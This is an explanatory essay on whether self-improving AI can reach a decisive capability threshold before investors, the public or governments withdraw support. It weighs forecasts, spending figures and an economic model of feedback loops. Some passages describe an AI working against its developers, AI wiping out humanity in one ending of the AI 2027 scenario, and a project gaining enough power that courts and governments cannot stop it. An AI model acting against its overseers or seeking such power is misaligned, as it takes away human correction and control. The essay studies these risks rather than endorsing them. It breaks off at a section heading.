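# Will self-improving AI reach a decisive threshold before its money and political support run out?

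## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI use their own artificial intelligence (AI) systems to do a growing share of the work of building the next ones. The work also takes a great deal of money, electricity and land. Much of this depends on investors, lenders, the towns that host data centres, and the governments that issue permits and write the rules, and any of them can withdraw their support.

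Whether self-improving AI reaches a decisive threshold before its money and political support run out depends on two lengths of time. The first is the time until AI systems are so capable that losing this support would no longer stop the project. The second is the time until the support runs out. If the threshold comes first, a later crash or change of government would matter little. If the support runs out first, progress slows or halts at whatever level it has reached, perhaps for a couple of years and perhaps for much longer. Nobody knows either length, and a change in one tends to change the other.

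### Recursive self-improvement and takeoff

Writers use the term *recursive self-improvement* in several conflicting ways. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and the company's co-founder Jack Clark, reserves it for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor without human help, and says no such system exists yet. Others apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) object that this definition could cover almost any technology in human history. A definition between these two is more useful for a question about timing: AI systems doing part or all of the research that produces more capable AI systems. By that definition the process has already started, and the open question is how far and how fast it will go.

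A *takeoff* is a period in which AI capabilities rise much faster than before because AI is doing the research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes the scale some people expect, with decades of scientific and technological development compressed into years or months. People inside and outside the industry are now considering this possibility. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among its authors, alongside academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

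The phrase "intelligence explosion" goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed every human at intellectual work could design still better machines, and an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. In an earlier sketch, Good (1962) suggested that a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times as much as one with that of a lizard, but that people could later ask such a machine to design a larger and far more economical one. The expensive machine would therefore have to be paid for before it could produce any savings.

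Good's "unquestionably" now looks too confident. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, recast Good's claim as a question about returns, meaning how much more intelligence a system gains when it uses its extra intelligence to improve itself. He compares this to a nuclear pile, where the outcome depends on how many new neutrons each neutron produces on average. If that number is below one, the reaction dies out, and the equivalent for AI is what Yudkowsky calls an "intelligence fizzle". If the AI's return is slightly above one, growth speeds up gradually along with the rest of the economy. If it is far above one, there is an intelligence explosion, in which the AI can reinvest its gains quickly without waiting for anyone to build new chip factories.

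That last detail matters because factories and power lines take years to build and somebody else has to pay for them. Outsiders have fewer chances to interrupt a loop that runs through software alone. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also says that earlier work neglected the time each pass through the loop takes, and concludes that truly runaway growth is harder to get than recent economic models imply.

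### What would count as a decisive threshold

A *decisive threshold* is a level of capability after which losing outside support would no longer stop the project. At least four levels could qualify. They protect against different losses, and the project need not reach them at the same time or in a fixed order.

Most public forecasts concern the full automation of AI research. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (May 2026) reported Clark's estimate of a better than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. Such forecasts can blur the distinction Cunningham and colleagues draw between research that could be automated and research that has been. Research is *automatable* once AI can make technical improvements as good as those of human researchers at the same cost, but companies might still employ the humans because of regulation or because they are slow to change.

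Automation alone would probably not free a project from its backers. Anthropic expects that in a fully automated world the supply of *compute*, the processing power that trains models, runs experiments and serves users, would largely set the pace of progress. A laboratory with no human researchers would still have to pay for electricity. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, which suggests that replacing every researcher, even with AI that ran for free, would leave about two thirds of that cost.

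*Self-sustaining acceleration* is a stricter test, requiring AI progress to keep speeding up even if human labour, training compute and other outside inputs stop growing. Automation does not guarantee it. Good's explosion may fail to happen if new ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out, or if one slow step holds up all the others. A rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues in September 2026 suggested that current systems fall short of self-sustaining acceleration but are moving towards it. They also allow for a temporary "growth spurt", which ends when AI has improved the parts of the work it is good at and the remaining parts set the pace. Even self-sustaining progress would still depend on existing inputs, so a project that reached this point could keep accelerating under a ban on new data centres, but could hardly survive a bankruptcy that shut down the ones it had.

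A third candidate is financial: revenue large enough to pay for further growth without new investors. AI companies are some way from this, since according to Cunningham and colleagues, investors' expectations finance more of their budgets than current revenue does. A company that passed this threshold could survive a fall in the markets, but it would be no better protected against a hostile legislature. A laboratory's research could also accelerate while it still depended on outside funding, because AI might become very good at optimising algorithms, where a computer can check the answer, but stay mediocre at the messier work that most customers would pay for. Or a company could have a useful, profitable product with little or no acceleration in its research.

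Another candidate threshold is enough economic, military or political power to override opponents. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced the extreme version under the name "decisive strategic advantage", which EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* defines as superiority sufficient for "complete world domination". The entry adds that this depends on circumstances, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. To keep going, a project needs only enough power that creditors, courts and governments can't make it stop. Power is the only candidate that would deal with every kind of lost support at once, and it is probably the hardest to measure in advance. But if a government holds the power, the company that built the system may be as dependent on outside support as before.

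So someone who says AI will "get there" before the money runs out may be making any of four claims, and evidence for the first is weak evidence for the fourth.

### Who can withdraw support, and how

*Support* is the money, public tolerance and political permission that an AI project needs to keep growing. The three come from different people, who act at different speeds.

Investors include shareholders and lenders. How much their mood matters to a project depends on its *runway*, which is how long it can keep spending at its present rate before it needs new money. A company with $18 billion in the bank that spends $1 billion a month more than it takes in has a runway of 18 months. Investors seldom take back money a company has already spent, but they can decline to supply more. They may withdraw gradually, by asking for higher interest, shorter loans or more collateral, or abruptly, as when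 nobody buys a new bond or a bank refuses to renew a loan that falls due. The prices of AI debt and shares were falling in the autumn of 2026, and a fall like that can begin with a gradual withdrawal that becomes abrupt.

An industry has a *social licence* when enough people tolerate it that it can still get permits, and voters and lawmakers do not turn against it. The licence is informal, and its loss usually shows up as a series of small refusals. Cunningham and colleagues, citing a report in The Economist, count at least 20 American data-centre projects that were stopped by local opposition in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth of projects over three years. Each refusal causes a delay, but the developer can often try the next county. A serious accident that people blamed on AI could shift opinion much faster.

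Governments and other institutions, such as courts, regulators and grid operators, control the formal permissions. They can withdraw support suddenly, through an order or an injunction, or gradually, through a longer queue for a grid connection, a new reporting duty, or a licence that takes a year instead of a month. An administration's stated philosophy doesn't reliably predict what it will do. Cunningham and colleagues say they gave political barriers more weight after the Trump administration, which had earlier taken a hands-off stance, reacted to Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model. Governments can also add support by spending public money where private money has left.

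Some interruptions don't fit neatly under any of these headings. Anthropic mentions a sudden drop in the supply of compute or electricity, which would slow research directly and make further investment more expensive. A company can also stop voluntarily.

### How each time changes the other

Money buys compute, and compute lets researchers, human or artificial, run more experiments. Better systems then bring in revenue and persuade investors to provide more money. As long as this cycle continues, rising capability brings a project nearer the threshold and extends its runway.

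Capability also frightens people, including some who know the field well. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported in September 2026 that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected a relatively gradual takeoff, now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. A result that persuades a lender to extend a loan may also persuade a voter that AI development should stop. Companies face the same tension. Fortune (2026) observed that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause just as it prepared to sell shares to the public. The essay Fortune was describing makes the more limited argument that the *option* of a pause should exist, and says that Anthropic would expect to slow down or stop if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Even so, the company needs the support of both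 investors, whom it tells about its growth, and the public, whom it tells about the dangers of its work.

The circle can also run in reverse. With less money, a project rents less compute, its research slows, its products improve less, and investors have less reason to invest again. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if progress still depends on adding compute, even minor obstacles to selling AI models would slow revenue and therefore the next round of expansion.

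Suppose, as an invented example, that a project must double its research output three times to reach the threshold, and each doubling takes 8 months. The project needs 24 months but has money for only 18, so it fails. If its own AI systems made research 1.5 times faster, it would need only 24 ÷ 1.5 = 16 months and would reach the threshold with two months of funding left.

Then lenders retreat, and the project can afford less compute. Without AI help, each doubling would now take 12 months, and all three would take 36. The AI systems still speed up research by a factor of 1.5, so the three doublings would take 36 ÷ 1.5 = 24 months, the same as at the start. To finish within 18 months, the systems would now have to double the speed of research, whereas a speed-up of about 1.33 would have been enough before the retreat.

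The timing of the lenders' retreat also matters. If they retreat only after two doublings, those have taken 10⅔ months and the last one takes 8 more, so the project misses by about three weeks.

The example leaves out two opposing effects. If lenders retreated, that would probably shorten the 18 months as well as slow the work. But AI help would also grow beyond 1.5, because in recursive self-improvement each more capable system helps more than the one before. Much of the disagreement about which outcome comes first is about which effect is larger.

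### Four measures

Evidence on capability comes mostly from two measures. A model's *time horizon*, developed by the research organisation METR, is how long a skilled human would need to do the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Anthropic gives a time horizon of about four minutes for its best model of March 2024 and 12 hours for a model from two years later. The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. Claude Opus 4.7 and its successor, Claude Opus 4.8, are one point apart on the index. Cunningham and colleagues use the index in their own calculation and warn that both measures have flaws.

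A *run rate* is recent revenue scaled to a full year. A company that took in $1 billion last month has a run rate of $12 billion, even if it took in far less than that over the past twelve months. *Capital expenditure* is spending on long-lived assets, which in the AI industry are mostly data centres and chips. A company must usually order these well before it knows how much they will earn.

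## Two early forecasts of a takeoff by 2027 or a slowdown around 2030

In 2024 and 2025, before the price of AI debt began to fall, several forecasters argued that the inputs to AI progress could not keep growing at their current rates much past 2030, so AI would either take off by about then or slow down. In April 2025 a separate group published a detailed scenario in which AI takes off in 2027, before those limits matter. Enough time has passed to check both forecasts against what companies have spent and built.

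### AGI by about 2030, or slower progress

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the deadline argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He measured progress in *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Nobody knows how much effective compute it would take to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that can do almost all cognitive work as well as people. It might take a hundred times more than GPT-4 did, or a billion times more.

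Aschenbrenner argued that this uncertainty is about how much compute AGI needs rather than about calendar years, and that the industry was increasing compute unusually fast. He expected effective compute to grow about 100,000-fold in four years and more than ten-billion-fold over the decade. Moore's law, the long-running trend in chip performance, gave a factor of 10 to 30 per decade even in its best years. AGI will come soon if it needs an amount of compute the industry will reach by the early 2030s, but it could take very long if it needs more.

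The argument works only if growth has to slow afterwards. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, argued that it does in *The case for AGI by 2030* (2025). He asked whether AI can earn enough to pay for its next round of training before the cost becomes unaffordable, and whether it can take over research before the industry runs out of people to hire. He expected both questions to be settled between about 2028 and 2032. 80,000 Hours' October 2026 update, *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, keeps those dates but treats chips, rather than money, as the tightest limit.

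Spending has to slow because the economy grows slowly. A developer that goes from a $1 million model to a $100 billion cluster of chips has multiplied its spending 100,000 times, and there isn't enough money in the world to do that again. Aschenbrenner thought a single cluster could cost at most $100 billion to $1 trillion. After that, budgets could grow only about as fast as the economy, at 2% a year. In 2025 Todd considered training runs of $10 billion affordable by 2028. Another tenfold increase would need hundreds of billions of dollars, more than the largest technology companies' annual profits. The step after that would be possible only if AI were already earning trillions or were a top military priority. By October 2026 the leading AI companies had a combined run rate of about $100 billion, and Todd treated money as the lesser problem.

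Electric power was the limit that worried Aschenbrenner most. In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of the same essay, he estimated that the largest training cluster of 2030 would need 100 gigawatts (GW), more than a fifth of US electricity production. He still thought America could supply that much power with natural gas, using about 1,200 new wells and $100 billion worth of power plants. The obstacles he saw were permits, regulation and climate commitments, which he called "entirely self-made".

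Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) gives a much smaller estimate of the power needed. It starts from Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose training used 27 megawatts, and assumes that the computation used in training keeps growing about fourfold a year. A run in 2030 would then use about 5,000 times as much computation. But chips would do four times more work per watt, less precise arithmetic would double that, and runs would last three times longer, which together would cut the power needed by a factor of 24. That leaves about 200 times Llama's power, or roughly 6 GW. A single campus might supply 2 to 5 GW by 2030, and a network of data centres 2 to 45 GW. Aschenbrenner's cluster was larger than this run would need, but most of the gap between 6 GW and his 100 GW comes from his much lower expectations for efficiency. Epoch AI concluded that power would probably be the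 first constraint, followed by chips, and that neither needed to stop the trend before 2030. Local opposition to data centres, which could make power scarcer than either estimate assumes, was not yet a large part of the discussion.

**Chip supply** has tightened faster than Aschenbrenner expected. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes nearly all the leading AI chips. AI used only a small share of TSMC's most advanced production in 2024, so AI companies could get more chips by outbidding the makers of mobile phones. Aschenbrenner expected AI to use about a quarter of that capacity in 2026 and all of it in 2028. According to 80,000 Hours, AI already used about half by October 2026, so its share can double only once more. After that, growth depends on new factories, which need machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Todd thinks ASML might be able to support only 20% annual growth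 in chip production from 2029. With chips improving by 30% a year, available compute would then grow by about 56% a year (1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56), after roughly tripling each year until then.

There is little sign of this slowdown yet. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reported in late October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

**Research staff** are the one input that AI might replace. Because new ideas get harder to find, steady progress requires a growing workforce. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025. At that rate it would have 300,000 by 2033, and its competitors would be trying to hire the same people. Todd thinks this growth can easily continue to the end of the decade but will probably slow in the early 2030s, unless AI can do the researchers' work by then.

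Besides these four inputs, scaling depends on how long things take to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in a laboratory's compute adds about a year between planning a project and using the result. A company can rent $30 million worth of chips almost at once. A $3 billion data centre takes one to two years to build, and a $300 billion investment would require a new chip factory, which takes four to five. Investors who are unsure of the returns will probably fund one step and see what it earns before deciding on the next. The trend at the time would have produced a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030, but these longer lead times delay it to about 2035.

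That matters for whether AI reaches the threshold before support runs out, because investors can stop funding at every step, and each step costs more than the last and takes longer to show results.

### The spending trend and what it would take to continue it

Spending has kept up with Aschenbrenner's forecast so far. The four largest spenders (Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) plan about $725 billion of capital expenditure in 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025, according to Financial Times figures reported by Tom's Hardware. The table below continues that growth rate to 2030 and compares the spending with US output, assuming output was about $30 trillion in 2025 and grows 4.5% a year including inflation.

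| Year | Four largest spenders | As a share of US output | World AI investment forecast by Aschenbrenner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.41 trillion | 1.4% | |
| 2026 | $0.73 trillion (planned) | 2.3% | about $0.5 trillion |
| 2027 | $1.3 trillion | 3.9% | over $1 trillion |
| 2028 | $2.3 trillion | 6.6% | about $2 trillion |
| 2029 | $4.0 trillion | 11% | |
| 2030 | $7.1 trillion | 19% | about $8 trillion |

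The two series are not strictly comparable, because the four companies also spend on things other than AI and Aschenbrenner counted spending worldwide. But they have about the same shape, and the last two rows are hard to believe. Situational Awareness offers some precedents. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost about 0.4% of US output in their peak years. British railway investment in the 1840s totalled about 40% of a year's output over the decade, or some 4% a year. The four companies would reach that level in 2027. The only parallels for spending 19% of output on one technology are wartime spending and the total investment of a whole economy.

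The companies couldn't pay the 2030 bill out of their own cash. Todd lists 2024 profits of $100 billion for Alphabet, $88 billion for Microsoft and $62 billion for Meta. Even if Amazon had earned as much as Alphabet, the four would have made $350 billion, less than half of what they planned to spend in 2026 and about a twentieth of the figure for 2030. Their cash flow is higher than their profit, because depreciation reduces profit without using cash. But tripling the $350 billion to allow for this and for growth since 2024 would still leave them needing about $6 trillion from outside to cover the 2030 bill.

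AI's customers could cover this spending. Revenue is growing much faster than spending. By Todd's count, the revenue of frontier AI companies tripled in 2024, grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and was growing at 5.5-fold a year through September 2026. If revenue starts at $100 billion and keeps growing 5.5-fold a year, it would overtake the spending in the table around the middle of 2028. Even if every dollar of revenue went into construction, outside funders and the companies' other businesses would have to cover about $0.7 trillion in the meantime. If growth falls back to threefold a year, revenue would not overtake spending until the middle of 2030, and the gap between 2027 and 2029 would add up to about $3.7 trillion. These estimates are crude, since AI companies have other costs and some of the spending serves other businesses. Still, they differ by about $3 trillion, and the industry has grown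 at both rates within the past three years.

Mainstream forecasters do not expect the trend to continue. Open Magazine's *The $1 Trillion AI Bet* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs projection that global AI-related investment will rise from about $1 trillion in 2026, or 0.9% of world output, to 1.3% in 2027 and only 1.4% in 2028. If the world economy grows by 5% a year before adjusting for inflation, investment would rise by about half in 2027 and about 13% in 2028. The slowdown would then come a little earlier than Todd expects, and the cause would be spending rather than chips.

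Aschenbrenner's record on other points is mixed. He expected a single large technology company to reach $100 billion a year in AI revenue by about the middle of 2026, but the frontier companies reached that figure only in combination. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), posted to the EA Forum in mid-2026, judges three of his main predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to call. The clearly wrong one was that freely available models would fall behind. This also affects the leading companies' revenue, since cheap rivals limit what they can charge.

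### How much slower progress would get

A common objection is that companies can make up for lower spending with more efficient algorithms. According to 80,000 Hours, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen tenfold every two years, or about threefold a year. Training compute has meanwhile grown about fourfold a year, so effective compute has grown 4 × 3 = 12-fold a year. If growth in training compute dropped to 1.5-fold a year while algorithms kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year. Progress would slow rather than stop, and what used to take two years would take 2 × ln 12 ÷ ln 4.5, or about 3.3 years.

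But algorithms improve partly because researchers have more compute for experiments. If algorithmic gains also dropped to 1.5-fold a year, effective compute would grow only 2.25-fold a year, and the same two years of progress would take about six. Todd gives similar estimates of three to five years if only compute growth slows and five to seven if growth in the research workforce slows too. Formal models of the feedback loop address whether AI researchers could keep algorithms improving without more compute.

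Others expect a much longer wait. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so repeating the six years of scaling since ChatGPT would take another 20 to 25 years. The author also expects developers to have used up most of the natural text on the internet by the time growth slows, and suspects that current methods for training models to reason may mostly bring out abilities the models already had. That suspicion looks weaker now, given how far reasoning models have since come in mathematics and programming.

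Todd says explicitly that growth would "slow more gradually" rather than halt. In 2025 he put the odds of transformative AI by about 2030 at 50:50. In October 2026 he gave 40% to a fast scenario in the next few years, 30% to a medium one in which transformative AI arrives before 2036, and 30% to everything else, and he warned that these numbers could move by 25 percentage points depending on the day. The medium scenario conflicts with a simple deadline around 2030, because transformative AI still arrives a few years later, despite slower growth in inputs.

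But a project that reaches the threshold late needs funding for longer, and slower progress can put investors off. In a scenario Todd describes, AI stays poor at long, messy tasks, revenue stops growing, freely available models catch up, profit margins shrink, and it becomes much harder to raise money for the next step. A gradual slowdown in the inputs could therefore end in a sharper loss of support. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a later report, expects growth to continue through the decade. The most credible reasons it gives for a departure from that trend are investor sentiment, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of AI research, which could make progress faster.

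### A takeoff in 2027

The other forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), describes that automation happening before any of the limits take effect. It is a scenario about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI, and his co-author Eli Lifland is a highly ranked competitive forecaster. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the scenario's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing, and that they accepted a trade-off between plausibility and detail. A story this specific is almost certain to be wrong in many places, but they wrote it to make one path concrete enough to argue about.

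| Date in the story | What the AI can do | Money and politics |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | OpenBrain prepares to train models far larger than GPT-4 | The company has spent about $100 billion on data centres |
| Early 2026 | AI assistants make algorithmic progress 50% faster | Rivals release comparable products |
| Late 2026 | A cheaper model takes over some of the work of junior programmers | Share prices rise 30% over the year; 10,000 people protest in Washington |
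| January 2027 | Agent-2, which never stops training, triples the pace of algorithmic progress | Only insiders and a few dozen officials know what it can do |
| February 2027 | China steals Agent-2 | The White House tightens its hold on OpenBrain's security |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 programs better than any human, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies | The public does not know about it |
| Mid-2027 | AI does most of OpenBrain's research, about ten times faster than humans alone | OpenBrain releases a smaller Agent-3; investors pour money into AI start-ups |
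| September 2027 | Agent-4 outdoes every human AI researcher and speeds up progress 50-fold | China is close behind |
| October 2027 | Researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them | A whistleblower goes to the press; officials join a committee overseeing the company |

The story then splits into two endings. In one, the committee keeps using Agent-4, and AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the other, the committee slows down, builds systems it can monitor, and develops a superintelligence controlled by a small group of people.

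Support could have failed at several points in the story, first at the end of 2026, when people are losing work to AI and protesting about it. This has little effect, partly because the products that upset workers are also making shareholders richer. Money never runs short later either. OpenBrain's revenue and valuation grow quickly enough that investors keep funding data centres, and there is no market crash or failed bond sale. There is some reason to assume this, since an AI that can replace white-collar workers ought to be extremely profitable. But the story depends heavily on investors' continued willingness to pay, because for most of it OpenBrain is spending on data centres well ahead of the revenue that would justify them.

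By October 2027, even before the leak makes things worse, about 60% of Americans disapprove of OpenBrain and only 25% approve. Secrecy and speed save the company. The public learns about each model months after OpenBrain starts using it internally, and only nine months separate Agent-2 from the crisis over Agent-4. Those months fall between the congressional elections of November 2026 and the presidential election of November 2028, so voters cannot act on their opinion at the national level.

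The government is the only party in the story that could have stopped the project in time, and it doesn't, mainly because of China. The theft of Agent-2, which might have been a reason to shut the work down, instead convinces officials that a pause would give Beijing the lead. Even in the slowdown ending, the government keeps supporting the project, and the President uses emergency powers to transfer computing power to OpenBrain from its American rivals. Humans lose control in one ending of *AI 2027* and keep it in the other, but the project doesn't run out of money or political permission in either.

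This is a reasonable choice for a scenario mainly about whether humans could control the AI. But because the scenario mostly assumes that support lasts, it is weak evidence on whether AI would reach the threshold before support runs out. Its most useful contribution is its explanation that support holds because everything happens too fast for anyone to withdraw it. If the same events took three or four years, investors would have several more funding decisions to make and voters at least one more national election.

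### How the scenario has held up

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) put progress on the quantitative measures at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. The group later raised this estimate to between 70 and 90%.

The average combines faster progress in revenue with slower progress in research. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, a member of the team wrote that AI revenue was ahead of the scenario, and further ahead than at the time of the grading, while company valuations were about on trend. The worst score, 17%, was for *uplift*, meaning how much AI speeds up the work of programmers and researchers. That score is low partly because the team had overestimated uplift in early 2025, before a METR study found that AI tools were slowing some experienced programmers down. The AI Futures Project told a reader that its estimate for late 2025 was about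 where it had originally put early 2025. Correcting the starting point therefore accounts for much of the shortfall, and the team says it badly wants better data. With that caveat, customers were spending on AI sooner than forecast and AI was helping research later, roughly the reverse of what one would expect if the money were about to run out first.

The grades can be converted into dates by assuming that the whole scenario slows evenly from its publication in April 2025. Agent-3, the superhuman programmer, originally arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace it would arrive in about March 2028, and at 90% in about May or June 2027. Agent-4 would arrive between December 2027 and around the start of 2029. These delays are not long, but they have consequences for financial and political support. If spending keeps growing by 77% a year, the four largest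 spenders will spend $1.3 trillion in 2027 and $2.3 trillion in 2028. At 65% of the pace, Agent-4 would arrive after the 2028 presidential election instead of a year before it.

The authors' own revised forecasts allow for more delay than that. As 80,000 Hours summarised them in October 2026, the AI Futures Project expected an "automated coder" between about 2027 and 2030, and AI that beats human experts at almost all cognitive tasks one to three years later. The team estimated that AI tools had roughly doubled the productivity of programmers at AI companies, and that the increase would reach 20-fold in 2028 if the trend continued, enough to noticeably speed up AI progress overall.

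The project also expects growth in compute to slow gradually after 2028, so the two forecasts have moved closer together. If an automated coder arrives at the early end of the project's range, compute will still be growing quickly and the companies will need about another trillion dollars of investment. If it arrives at the late end, in 2030, limited chip production may already be slowing the industry, and keeping spending on its present trend would take about a fifth of US output.

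## A 2026 economic model of self-sustaining AI progress

Both forecasts rest on guesses about how strongly AI research feeds back on itself. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues express that strength as a number that AI companies could in principle measure. They also derive a condition for acceleration to sustain itself after outside inputs stop growing. This condition applies fairly directly to a plateau in AI funding.

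### Algorithms, capabilities and the loop between them

The model builds on a general model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Its central quantity is *algorithmic efficiency*, written A, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method lets a developer train an equally good AI model with half the compute, A doubles. A rose about 700-fold by 2026, judged by the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019.

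In Jones's version, the flow of new improvements depends on the amount of research labour, L, and on A itself. Past discoveries can give researchers better tools or leave them only the harder problems. Economists compare such effects using *elasticity*, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input while the other inputs stay the same. With an elasticity of 0.5, 1% more input gives 0.5% more output, and doubling the input multiplies the output by 2^0.5, or about 1.41.

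The *self-feedback elasticity* is the percentage increase in the flow of new improvements that results from a 1% rise in A. Progress accelerates only if this elasticity exceeds 1, because a larger A needs proportionally more new improvements to keep growing at the same percentage rate. Economists find values well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, so those industries need ever more researchers to keep growing steadily.

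Cunningham and colleagues then add AI capabilities, C. Algorithmic efficiency and training compute, T, together determine C, and C joins human labour in producing new improvements. This creates a second loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of its two elasticities, and acceleration sustains itself if

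self-feedback elasticity + (elasticity of C to A × elasticity of new improvements to C) > 1.

In an invented example, the self-feedback elasticity is 0.5, a 1% rise in A raises capabilities by 0.5%, and a 1% rise in capabilities raises the flow of improvements by 0.6%. The second loop contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the total elasticity is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. When A doubles, the flow of improvements grows only by a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74, so A's percentage growth rate falls by 13%.

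Now suppose AI becomes a better researcher, so that 1% more capability raises the flow of improvements by 1.2%. The second loop then contributes 0.6, the total is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, and the growth rate rises by 7% with every doubling. The table shows both cases and the boundary between them, assuming the first doubling takes a year.

| Total | Growth of A with outside inputs frozen | First three doublings | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
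|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | slows | 12, 13.8 and 15.8 months | about 20 years |
| 1.0 | stays constant | 12 months each | 10 years |
| 1.1 | accelerates | 12, 11.2 and 10.4 months | about 7.5 years |

At 1.1, the doublings shorten fast enough that infinitely many would fit into about 15 years. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "intelligence explosion" only for growth like this, which reaches infinity in a finite time. No real process would do that, and they expect the elasticities to change along the way.

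### If funding stops growing

If a company stopped adding staff and chips, its algorithms would still improve at a rising rate with a total of 1.1, but at a gradually falling rate with a total of 0.8. In the second case, after A had doubled twice, which would take a little over two years, it would still be growing at about three quarters of its original rate.

The loss of new training compute would hurt sooner. If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, as 80,000 Hours estimated, compute accounts for 56% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. Freezing training compute would immediately cut that growth by more than half, even for a company past the threshold. Algorithms would need about five years to make up the lost speed with a total of 1.1, and about one year with a total of 1.5. So crossing the threshold by a small margin wouldn't help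 a company much if its investors left that year.

### What could weaken the loop

The elasticities fall if one input runs short and the others cannot replace it. **Human labour** could be that input if AI can write code and run tests but lacks "taste", a researcher's sense of which ideas are worth trying. **Experimental compute** could also run short, because researchers test ideas by training trial models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training of released models.

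**Inference compute**, the compute that runs trained models, determines how many AI researchers a company can run. METR tested how much AI agents gain from more of it on NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Human contributors' labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in training speed. AI agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but their gains nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. The agents' results fit the view that agents quickly use up the easy improvements, but they are only suggestive because they come from a single run on a single problem.

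Researchers disagree about the role of data in AI progress. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that most of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from better data, and that some of those gains, such as those from filtering low-quality text out of the training set, may be available only once. Other work suggests that new algorithms mostly get more out of the same data. AI systems might also help build the practice tasks that later models train on.

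**Training compute** is the bottleneck most relevant to a funding stop, because recent algorithmic gains have been larger for large models. One estimate puts the gain from better algorithms at 2.5-fold a year for frontier models and 1.5-fold for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, where T is training compute and A is the level of algorithmic progress. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until the company buys more compute. They also suggest that this case may be too pessimistic. Companies may have found methods that suit large models because their compute kept growing, and a company with a fixed supply would look for methods that suit that supply.

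The loop can also weaken because AI is good at only part of the work. Suppose training a model has two steps that each cost $50 million. AI makes one of them ten times cheaper, which lowers the total from $100 million to $55 million. Another tenfold saving on the same step lowers the total only to $50.5 million, and shrinking savings like these end a growth spurt.

### The loop that runs through money

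So far money has been an outside input, but AI also earns money that pays for more compute. When Cunningham and colleagues add this economic loop to the model, the condition becomes that three contributions must sum to more than 1: one from the research loop, one from money spent on training compute and data, and one from money spent on compute for experiments and AI researchers.

For the invented company with a total of 0.8, the research loop contributes 0.3 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6 on the scale of the new condition. Suppose a 1% rise in capability raises the company's budget by 0.5%, and the extra spending contributes 0.25 through training compute and 0.25 through experiments and AI researchers. The sum is then 0.6 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.1, so the company's progress accelerates. If its budget stops responding to capability, both spending contributions fall to zero, the sum drops to 0.6, and progress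 slows.

This company's acceleration depends on people continuing to pay more for better models. An outsider might think it had reached the threshold, because its models improve faster each year and AI does more of the research. Money from investors, which depends on their expectations, makes up more of AI companies' budgets than revenue does. Better models could therefore attract much more money in a boom and no extra money in a selloff, even if they kept improving at the same rate.

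Cunningham and colleagues have not yet calibrated the three-part condition, which they list as future work, but they expect the economic loop to be slower than the research loop. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which about nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. This is a reason for caution about the wider economy, although the AI companies' own revenue has been growing severalfold a year.

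### Where the 15% and the 9% come from
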